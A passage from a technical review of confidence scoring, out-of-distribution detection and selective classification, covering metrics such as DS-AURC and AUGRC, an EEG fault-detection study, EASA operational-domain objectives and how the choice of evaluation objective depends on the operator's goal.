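| None | 202.4 | 367.6 | 241.4 | 98.1 |
| Energy | 198.0 | 342.0 | 240.8 | 97.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 201.8 | 355.1 | 226.2 | 77.3 |
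| ViM | 198.4 | 321.1 | 231.7 | 81.9 |
| KNN | 197.3 | 334.7 | 229.3 | 79.1 |

The best addition in the table lowered DS-AURC by 13% on CIFAR-100 and 21% on ImageNet when the new classes were far from the training data, but by only 3% and 6% when they were near it. The gains at the best operating point were smaller. On ImageNet, adding Mahalanobis distance raised the F1 score from 79.05% to 79.26% under far shift and from 70.55% to 70.56% under near shift.

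Li and colleagues introduce the new measures by comparing two CIFAR-100 networks, one trained with ordinary cross-entropy and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD inputs, but its AURC on ID images was worse. The network with ordinary training scored better on both DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

The dilemma in this example depends on the OOD score and test set. With MSP and the full collection of OOD sets, ordinary training was better at both tasks. With KNN as the OOD score, CutMix had a better (lower) DS-AURC than ordinary training under far shift, at 312 against 335, but a worse one under near shift, at 217 against 197. A joint measure gives a clear ranking of two networks only once the scores and the mixture of inputs are fixed.

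### A rectangle or a sloped line

A rule that applies a separate threshold to each score accepts the inputs in a rectangular corner of a plot of the two scores. The optimal rule from the earlier section instead adds the risk to a weighted likelihood ratio and compares the sum with a threshold, so its boundary is a sloped line. Both rules have two settings, which are two thresholds for the first and a weight and a threshold for the second.

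With the earlier weight of 0.1 and limit of 0.2 on the sum, the optimal rule accepts an input with a risk of 0.15 and a ratio of 0.2, and also one with a risk of 0.02 and a ratio of 1.5, because each has a total of 0.17. A rectangle that accepts both must allow risks up to 0.15 and ratios up to 1.5. It therefore also accepts an input with a risk of 0.15 and a ratio of 1.5, whose total of 0.30 is over the limit.

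Li and colleagues say that it is hard to reject both ID errors and OOD inputs with a single score. Franc and colleagues prove that the right single score can do this at least as well as separate thresholds on two scores, if the designer knows the classifier's conditional risk and the likelihood ratio between OOD and ID data. The practical advantage of two thresholds is that the scores don't need a common scale, as they would if they were added together.

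The shape probably matters little for inputs far from the training data. Either rule rejects them because their ratio is so high, while most ID inputs have a ratio near zero. The shape matters more for new classes close to the training data, where both terms have moderate values, but existing scores estimate the ratio poorly there. Li and colleagues tested SIRC and the black-box plug-in rule as single scores, but they didn't test a weighted sum with its weight tuned as freely as the two thresholds. Their results therefore don't show which shape works better in practice.

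In one side experiment, they swap the roles of the two scores. Their acceptance rule treats both scores alike, so this should barely change the results. Yet they report a near-shift DS-AURC of 198 with ViM as the OOD score and MSP as the ID score, and 673 with the roles swapped. They conclude that ViM is a poor ID score, but the difference more likely comes from the calculation than from ViM.

### What AURC rewards

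AURC has faults of its own. It weighs errors very unevenly, because an error near the top of the ranking adds to the risk at every later coverage, and at low coverage it is one of only a few accepted predictions. With n inputs, an error at rank k adds

(1/n) · (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)

to the average risk. Traub, Bungert and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. It replaces selective risk with the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. This is the numerator of selective risk, without the division by coverage. The table shows what one error adds to each measure among 1,000 inputs, multiplied by 1,000.

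| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Moving an error from rank 1 to rank 100 removes about 70% of its effect on AURC but only 10% of its effect on AUGRC. AURC's heavy weight on the top ranks is a problem when test labels are unreliable. Jaeger and colleagues looked at the most confident ID errors on BREEDS and found that they came from ambiguous labels, as in a picture of a bird in front of a monitor, rather than real mistakes. A few such pictures can noticeably change an AURC. But an operator who plans to answer only the safest tenth of inputs has good reason to care about the top ranks.

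AUGRC also has a simple relation to the other measures. If a is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC compares right with wrong predictions, then

AUGRC = a · (1 − a) · (1 − AUROC) + (1 − a)² / 2

The first term falls when the ranking improves, and the second depends only on accuracy.

### The mixture of inputs

Both areas depend on how many OOD inputs the test contains, which often reflects nothing more than the size of a public dataset. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC of

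(1 − a) + a · ln(a)

where a is now the share of correct predictions in the whole test. In FD-Shifts, the convolutional network for CIFAR-100 faced 10,000 new-class images from CIFAR-10 or 26,032 from SVHN. After the deletion of ID errors, correct predictions made up 40% of the CIFAR-10 test and 21% of the SVHN test.

| New classes | Correct share | AURC of MSP | AURC of a perfect score | AUROC of MSP |
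|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3% | 312 | 231 | 86.4% |
| SVHN | 20.6% | 533 | 469 | 88.4% |

MSP's AURC is much worse against SVHN, although MSP separates SVHN images from correct predictions slightly better. Most of each AURC value comes from the mix of ID and OOD images in the test set, and no confidence score could remove that part. The same effect probably explains why Li and colleagues report a higher AURC for far than for near new classes on CIFAR-100. MSP separated each of these groups from ID images almost equally well, with AUROCs of 79.3% and 80.8%.

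Scores can be compared when they are tested on the same mixture and classifier, but a different mixture can reverse their ranking, as the break-even point for Mahalanobis distance showed. An AURC from a benchmark therefore doesn't predict a deployed system's error rate unless the benchmark has a similar share of new classes.

### Thresholds chosen with the answers in view

DS-F1 and DS-AURC are computed by searching for the best thresholds on the test data. Li and colleagues prove that adding a second score can never make either measure worse, since the search can set the second threshold so low that it rejects nothing. The guarantee doesn't hold for an operator who has to fix thresholds in advance. Even a random second score could appear to help slightly, because the search would keep any thresholds that happened to work well on the test data.

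To check this more realistically, they chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to new CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. The table compares the resulting F1 scores with those for thresholds tuned on the digits test itself.

| Rule | Thresholds fixed in advance | Thresholds tuned on the test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
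| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

The two-score rule stayed ahead, which supports Li and colleagues' approach. But adding MSP to ReAct gained only 1.1 points with fixed thresholds, while the two-score rule lost 5.9 points because the thresholds came from the wrong kind of OOD input. The MSP threshold chosen in advance was 0.927, but the best one for the digits was 0.371. Li and colleagues also used OOD validation images, which a designer may not have, to set the internal parameters of the OOD scores.

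### Classifiers of different accuracy

ConfidNet's results on CIFAR-100 show why Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC to AUROC. ConfidNet had an AUROC of 88.9% for separating correct from incorrect predictions, compared with 87.5% for MSP with dropout. But dropout raised the network's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%, which gave MSP with dropout the better (lower) AURC, at 67.0 against 72.7 for ConfidNet. The formula for AUGRC gives the same order. An earlier paper on ConfidNet had reported it as the better method based only on how well it ranked predictions.

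A lower AURC can be misleading as evidence of a better confidence score, because AURC also depends on how many predictions are correct. In the transformer's test on held-out iWildCam classes, dropout lowered the AURC of MSP from 267 to 163, but its AUROC also fell slightly, from 86.1% to 84.5%. Correct predictions made up 61% of the test with dropout and 49% without it, perhaps because each run held out different classes. A perfect score would have had an AURC of about 88 with dropout and 160 without it, so most of the apparent gain came from the larger share of correct predictions.

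Better training can improve both accuracy and ranking. Li and colleagues propose SURE+, a training method that blends training images with each other and with pictures of textures, optimizes for flat minima, and averages the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7% and lowered the AURC of MSP on ID images from 61.6 to 39.4. The AURC of a perfect ranking would have fallen from 27.9 to 18.0 through higher accuracy alone, which accounts for about 10 points of the 22-point drop. Most of the rest reflects a better ranking of errors.

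SURE+ also lowered MSP's DS-AURC for near new classes from 202 to 173, whereas adding a second score to the ordinary network never brought the figure below 196. SURE+ wasn't always best on ImageNet. With ReAct as the added score, its near-shift DS-AURC was 145, compared with 141 for a simpler method that only blends images, although SURE+ had higher accuracy.

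## Which objective suits which reliability goal?

We can't rank confidence scores by any measure until we decide which inputs the system should reject, and that depends on the operator's goal. The table matches each of six common goals to an objective.

| Goal | Suitable objective | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors among accepted predictions | Failure detection | Selective risk at the coverage in use |
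| Keeping the system available | Failure detection | Coverage at the highest tolerable risk |
| Never labelling an input that has no valid label | OOD detection, new classes only | Share of new-class inputs accepted |
| Noticing that the data source has changed | OOD detection, including covariate shift, over many inputs | False alarms and delay before a true alarm |
| Staying within validated conditions | Checks on operating conditions, with OOD detection for what no instrument records | Share of inputs outside the limits accepted |
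| Choosing inputs to label next | Depends on what the labels are for | Gain per label |

### Few errors and few referrals

Suppose a hospital assigns a loss of 50 to a wrong diagnosis and 5 to referring a scan to a doctor. If the classifier has probability r of being wrong about a scan, Chow's rule accepts its prediction when 50r < 5, or when r is below 10%.

Only r matters here, so the hospital needs a score that ranks scans by their chance of error. If all scans have a valid label and come from the machines the hospital used to test the classifier, ordinary selective classification is enough.

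Availability requires the same ranking. If the doctors can review only 100 of every 1,000 scans, the system should refer the 100 with the highest r. If the next scan on the list has an r of 14%, answering it costs 7 on average, so one more appointment would save the hospital 2. An OOD detector could fill some of the 100 appointments with unfamiliar scans that the classifier would have diagnosed correctly.

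### A scan from an untested machine

Suppose a scan arrives from a machine the hospital has never tested with this classifier, and the system estimates a 2% chance of error. Answering has an expected loss of 1 and referral has a loss of 5, so the rule accepts the prediction. A doctor might still reasonably refer the scan.

One reason is that the 2% comes from experience with other machines. Suppose the estimate either holds for the new machine or fails completely, in which case the classifier is wrong half the time. If the chance of complete failure is q, the overall chance of error is

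0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q

This exceeds 10% when q is more than one in six. A doctor with that much doubt about the machine should refer the scan, even if the only goal is to avoid serious errors.

Referral can also be worthwhile when q is lower, because the doctor's diagnosis shows whether the classifier was right. Suppose q is one in ten and the machine will produce 1,000 scans. The overall chance of error is 6.8%, so under the rule the classifier answers all of them. Referring the first 50 costs about 80 more than answering them, but 50 diagnoses are easily enough to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 50%. If the classifier turns out to fail, the hospital can refer the other 950 scans at a cost of 5 each, instead of the average of 25 per scan that wrong answers would have cost. That saves 19,000 in one case out of ten, or 1,900 on average. The rule leaves out this benefit because it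 is applied to each scan separately.

The errors would also be clustered. Answering all 1,000 scans would produce 68 errors on average, but the actual number would be either about 20 or about 500. A hospital that could cope with 68 errors may not accept a one-in-ten chance of about 500.

### Source and accuracy in EEG recordings

A single wrong setting on a recording device can make a classifier fail badly. Bomatter and Gouk tested this in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (August 2026) with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained a classifier to tell normal from abnormal recordings on TUAB, a hospital collection with more than 2,300 participants. Each input was a two-second segment with 19 channels, each sampled 100 times per second.

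They then altered the test segments to imitate technical faults, such as swapped electrodes or a wrong filter. These changes are covariate shift, because each segment keeps its correct label. In one test, the altered segments had 200 readings per second. The network therefore received one second of brain activity instead of two, and every wave looked half as fast as it was.

Bomatter and Gouk compared scores from the classifier, including MSP, with scores from a generative model trained on the recordings without labels. The generative model turns random noise into realistic EEG in small steps. To compute one of its scores, Signal in the Noise (SITN), the steps are run backwards from a segment to noise, and the result is compared with the Gaussian noise used in training. Unfamiliar segments usually produce noise that looks different. Bomatter and Gouk also helped develop SITN, so an independent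 test would be useful.

The table gives the AUROC for separating unaltered segments from altered ones. Log-likelihood is the generative model's estimate of how probable a segment is.

| Change to the recording | MSP | Log-likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 38.3% | 14.3% | 98.9% |
| Two channels swapped | 54.9% | 60.7% | 75.4% |
| Bipolar reference scheme | 75.2% | 94.0% | 99.6% |
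| Filter weakens activity below 2 Hz | 51.4% | 47.5% | 60.4% |
| Filter weakens activity above 15 Hz | 51.1% | 1.6% | 99.0% |

MSP was close to chance in most tests. It was worse than chance at 200 Hz because the classifier tended to be more confident about the altered segments. SITN did best in every test on this dataset.

The pattern for the two scores reversed when Bomatter and Gouk looked at accuracy on unaltered segments. Accuracy rose with MSP, except at the highest values, where it dropped. SITN was little help in telling which of these predictions were right, although accuracy fell among the 1% of segments with the most extreme SITN scores.

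Bomatter and Gouk's decision diagram sends each segment to both an OOD detector and an uncertainty estimator, and either can make the system abstain or hand the case to an expert. They set the detector's SITN threshold to reject about 1% of ordinary segments. For the estimator, they converted MSP into a calibrated probability that the prediction is correct and rejected segments below 60%. They needed no OOD examples to set either threshold.

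They tested this system on equal numbers of unaltered and 200 Hz segments. The table converts their results to 1,000 segments of each kind.

| Rule | Unaltered segments answered | 200 Hz segments answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32.5% |
| SITN | 985 | 5 | 19.3% |
| MSP | 881 | 903 | 30.7% |
| Both | 869 | 5 | 15.9% |

The classifier was right on 80.5% of the unaltered segments but only about 54.5% of the 200 Hz ones, where guessing would give 50%. MSP accepted more of the 200 Hz segments than of the unaltered ones. SITN rejected nearly all of the 200 Hz segments, including more than 500 correct predictions, but few of those were worth keeping because the classifier's accuracy on these segments was so close to chance.

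SITN's large advantage over MSP depends on half of the segments being faulty. If only about 10% were, SITN alone and MSP alone would each answer about 88% of segments and get about 19% of those wrong. Below that share, MSP alone would give the lower error rate. Using SITN to guard against faulty segments would still reduce coverage very little, since it rejected only 1.5% of the unaltered segments.

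The choice of rule also depends on how bad a referral is compared with an error. A threshold of 60% makes sense if a referral is 0.4 times as bad. The total loss for the 2,000 segments is then equivalent to 650 errors without rejection, 634 with MSP, 595 with SITN and 589 with both, so adding MSP to SITN reduces the loss by only about 1%. If a referral is only a tenth as bad as an error, as in the scan example, referring every segment would be better than using any of the four rules in the table. The hospital would then need a stricter MSP threshold or a better classifier.

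The published test of the combined system also uses a fault that SITN detects almost perfectly. SITN would miss many more segments if the fault were two swapped channels, so the 200 Hz result is close to a best case.

### Inputs with no valid label

An EEG segment recorded at the wrong sampling rate still has a correct label, but a skin cancer classifier has no correct label for a photograph of a burn. A perfect failure detector would therefore reject the photograph. A designer may still want to measure performance on such inputs separately, because a low overall error rate can hide failures on them.

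Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, of which 5 belong to new classes and 50 are ID errors. If a failure detector rejects 45 of the ID errors and nothing else, 10 errors remain among 955 answers, a selective risk of about 1%. Those 10 errors include all 5 new-class inputs. If such mistakes are especially harmful, the designer should set a separate limit on the share of new-class inputs accepted, or penalize them more heavily in the combined rule.

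No threshold can guarantee "never" unless it rejects everything or the new classes are easy to separate, which ID data alone can't show.

Language models face a related problem with questions that have no answer. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the reply is wrong, but a correct answer exists. If someone asks for the birthday of a person who never existed, any date the model gives is wrong. A good estimate of the chance of error would flag both replies, but the model needs better knowledge in the first case and has to point out the false premise in the second. Unlike a cat-and-dog classifier, a language model can correctly reply that a question has no answer.

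In 2025, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues released AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions that are unanswerable, underspecified or based on a false premise. They found that training models for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, although this training usually helps with difficult problems that have answers. The models they tested are now old, so the figure may not hold for current ones, but the result suggests that accuracy on answerable questions is a poor predictor of behaviour on unanswerable ones.

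### Noticing a change of source

If a hospital's EEG machine starts recording at the wrong rate, an engineer needs to find the fault and correct the setting. Referring each patient to a doctor leaves the fault in place. The hospital therefore wants to know whether its recent recordings, taken together, still come from the usual distribution.

A score that is weak on single inputs can be strong on groups. SITN had an AUROC of only 60.4% for the filter that weakens activity below 2 Hz. Suppose its scores follow bell curves of equal width for filtered and unfiltered segments, and the monitor averages n independent segments. The AUROC for telling a filtered group from an unfiltered one is then

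Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(0.604))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. This gives 91% for groups of 25 segments and 99.6% for groups of 100. Segments from one patient are not independent, so in practice the monitor should average over many patients.

For this goal, the score shouldn't depend on how confident the classifier is. Bomatter and Gouk see their results as support for *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, and their MSP results do fit its criticism of classifier-based scores. But that paper also argues that generative models are not a principled solution. It warns that different definitions of a "typical" input can behave very differently, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

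The EEG results partly confirm this warning. Log-likelihood failed when a change smoothed the signal, because the generative model gave its highest values to completely flat segments. DoSE, which checks whether several statistics of the generative model have typical values, had an AUROC of 55.6% for a sampling rate of 125 Hz, compared with 94.7% for SITN. On a second dataset, CAUEEG, DoSE did slightly better than SITN in six of 15 tests. A generative model can therefore produce a good score, but it doesn't guarantee one.

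Data from a new source can also resemble the training data. CAUEEG comes from a different hospital than TUAB, yet SITN trained on TUAB barely separated the two, with an AUROC below 55%. When Bomatter and Gouk trained it on CAUEEG instead, the AUROC was 74%. They suggest that the recordings in CAUEEG may resemble a subset of those in TUAB. A hospital that needs to know exactly where a recording came from should check the file's metadata.

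When a detector finds a new source, someone still has to check how well the classifier works on it. In a smaller experiment, Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier on one person imagining movements of the left or right hand, then tested it on eight others. SITN clearly separated the first person from all the others. Compared with the first person, accuracy was considerably lower for six of the eight but higher for the other two, so rejecting all eight would have excluded the two people for whom the classifier was most accurate. MSP confidence was highest for those two people, but third highest for someone for whom accuracy fell below chance.

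### Staying within validated conditions

Aviation regulators want a system to operate only under conditions for which its developer has evidence of good performance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). In objective EXP-05 of its concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, EASA asks the developer to design the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution".

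Keeping inputs within an approved range is a different requirement from keeping their distribution the same as in validation. Suppose a landing system is approved for visibility above five kilometres, and it misses the runway in 1% of images in clear air and 6% in permitted haze. If 10% of the validation images were hazy, the expected error rate is 1.5%. If 60% of images in a new region are hazy, it rises to 4%, although every image is within the permitted range. A monitor has to examine many images to detect the change in the proportion of hazy ones.

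EASA also wants the system to indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04) and to monitor whether that confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07). The concept paper therefore includes checks on both the input and the prediction, much like the EEG decision diagram. It also recommends recording data from daily operation, partly so that developers can look for drift in the inputs.

These objectives aren't yet binding rules. EASA presents Issue 02 as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) reports that it published Issue 02 in March 2024, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026.

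Engineers define an ODD through conditions such as altitude, weather or camera type, so it differs from the training distribution. An aircraft above its permitted altitude is outside the ODD even if the camera image looks ordinary, and an unusual runway may be within the ODD although nothing like it appeared in training. Instruments can measure many ODD conditions directly, so image-based OOD detection is most useful for conditions that no instrument records, such as dirt on a lens.

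The hospital also has a reason to refer the scan from the untested machine regardless of its estimated error, because the model hasn't been validated on that machine. If the hospital has approval only for certain machines, a low r doesn't extend that approval to a new one. To extend it, the hospital has to collect evidence for the new machine, which the referred scans can supply.

### Choosing inputs to label next

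Experts have time to label only some of the inputs that a deployed system receives, and which ones they should label depends on the goal. If the goal is to improve the classifier on its known classes, a developer can start with inputs it probably misclassifies, although labeling the ambiguous ones may help little. If the goal is to find new classes, the developer needs a detector for inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

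Neither kind of score should be used alone to select the inputs that experts label to estimate an error rate. Suppose a classifier makes 9,000 confident predictions with an error rate of 2% and 1,000 uncertain ones with an error rate of 40%. The overall error rate is 5.8%. Experts who label only the uncertain inputs would find 40%, and they wouldn't notice if the error rate among the confident ones later rose to 10%. They would also miss problems like the EEG classifier's drop in accuracy at the highest MSP values.

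A better plan is to draw a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size. With 200 labels per group, experts would find about 4 errors among the confident predictions and about 80 among the uncertain ones. These counts give the correct overall error rate, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. If a source detector flags a new machine, inputs from that machine can form a third group.

### Should a detector be judged by the classifier's errors?

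Guérin and colleagues think researchers should always judge a monitor attached to a classifier by the classifier's errors, because labelled test sets let them count those errors directly. This position doesn't rule out detectors that examine an input's source, because they describe OOD detection and failure detection as ways to evaluate a monitor, not as types of monitor. SITN never uses the classifier, yet it prevented far more errors than MSP in the EEG test with equal numbers of unaltered and 200 Hz segments. It would do well in an evaluation based on errors, as long as the test included enough unfamiliar inputs.

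The opposing approach treats detecting new classes as a separate task. Examples are the survey of generalized OOD detection by Yang and colleagues and OpenOOD, a benchmark with several of the same authors. One argument for this approach is that whether a class is new doesn't depend on the network, so researchers can keep the same test when they change networks, and compare detectors without the network's ID errors affecting the result.

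However, a test limited to new classes would have missed every fault in the EEG study. Bomatter and Gouk note that the survey allows for other kinds of shift in high-risk applications. They recommend testing OOD detection together with performance on a relevant prediction task wherever possible. They also recommend keeping the results for OOD detection and model uncertainty separate.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* suggests that when images come from another hospital, many users would prefer a classifier that still works to a detector that only reports the change of source. It doesn't recommend flagging every such change.

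The choice of objective depends largely on what happens after an alarm. If the system withholds one prediction, the alarm is useful when that prediction would have been wrong, so Guérin and colleagues' standard fits. If the alarm leads an engineer to inspect a machine or a developer to add a class, it can be useful even when the prediction was right, and counting it as a false alarm would penalise the detector for a useful alarm.
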